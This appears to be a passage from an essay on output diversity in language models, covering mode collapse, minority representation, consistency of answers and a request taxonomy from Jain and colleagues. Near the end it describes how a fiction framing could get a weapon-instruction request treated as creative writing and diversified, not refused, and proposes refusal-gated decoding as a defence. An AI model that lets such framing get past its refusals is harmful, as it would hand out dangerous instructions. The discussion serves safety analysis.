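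Diversity matters for safety mainly if varied copies of a model would catch one another's errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model that tends to miss a security flaw when writing software will tend, for the same reasons, not to test for it. None of these experiments measures whether training with DivPO or DARLING, or prompting with verbalized sampling, reduces the overlap between the flaws missed in writing and those missed in testing.

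### Minority views and consistent answers

Some arguments for diversity concern what people read rather than how systems fail. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Ian Rios-Sialer argues that training data under-represents minorities and that mode collapse removes much of the representation they do have. He regards this as a safety problem because it harms the people left out and could gradually narrow everyone's sense of what is possible.

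In one test, Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse. The model usually wrote about a female nurse in a relationship with a man. When the opening words made the nurse male, same-sex relationships became more common. When the opening mentioned a nurse "and his partner", the model sometimes twisted the story to make the nurse a woman.

One prompt and one older model can't show how much harm such defaults cause. Most nurses are women, so a story generator that mostly wrote about female nurses would be accurate about gender. The objection to such defaults is much stronger when the less common case almost never appears. Restoring the base model's distribution would only partly address the objection, because the base model learned from the same incomplete data.

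Random variation is also a poor way to represent minority views on contested questions. If 20% of people hold a view and a model gives it in 20% of its replies, the overall proportions are right, but each user sees only one side. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) distinguishes variety across replies from a single reply that covers several perspectives. The single reply is usually more useful to someone trying to understand a dispute.

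Dhingra also sets out the case for consistency. Refusals should hold when a request is reworded, factual answers should agree with the evidence, and advice on medicine, law or finance should follow professional standards. Some requests need both consistency and variety. A person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain should get the same facts about dosages and drug interactions every time, along with a range of treatments to consider.

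Consistency is valuable only when the answer is right. If a model always recommends the same wrong dose, every patient who asks gets the wrong dose. Varying the dose at random wouldn't fix this, but a developer could sample several answers privately and, if they disagree, check them before showing one to the patient. Agreement is weaker evidence that the dose is right, because the samples may share an error.

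### Matching variety to the request

The most defensible position is that the right amount of variety depends on the request. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, turn this idea into a prompting method with eight categories:

| Request | What should vary |
|---|---|
| A question with one correct answer | Nothing |
| A question with several correct answers | Which correct answer appears |
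| A random choice, such as a die roll | The outcome |
| A maths problem | The method, but not the result |
| A practical design problem | The strategy |
| A question about history or society | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Elements such as plot, tone and setting |
| Advice or opinion | The viewpoint |

The model first classifies the request and is then told to vary the relevant feature. Jain and colleagues report that this increases variety where users want it and preserves consistency elsewhere. The categories also help measure variety. In a study with 22 people, language model judges that used the categories had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with human judgements of whether two answers differed meaningfully, compared with 0.78 for an embedding measure.

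None of the eight categories covers harmful requests. A harmful request that fits none of them can be left to the model's default behaviour, which would normally be to refuse. The danger comes from harmful requests that do fit a category, such as a request for a story whose plot depends on working instructions for a weapon. If the system treats this as ordinary creative writing, it will try to diversify the output when the model should refuse.

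Refusal-gated decoding and quality-gated rewards could provide some protection. With refusal-gated decoding, for example, a developer could first check whether the model would refuse, and choose what kind of variety to use only if it would answer.

That would still leave requests such as the one about chronic pain, where the treatments should vary but the dosages should not. A system that assigns one category to the whole request can't handle the two differently.
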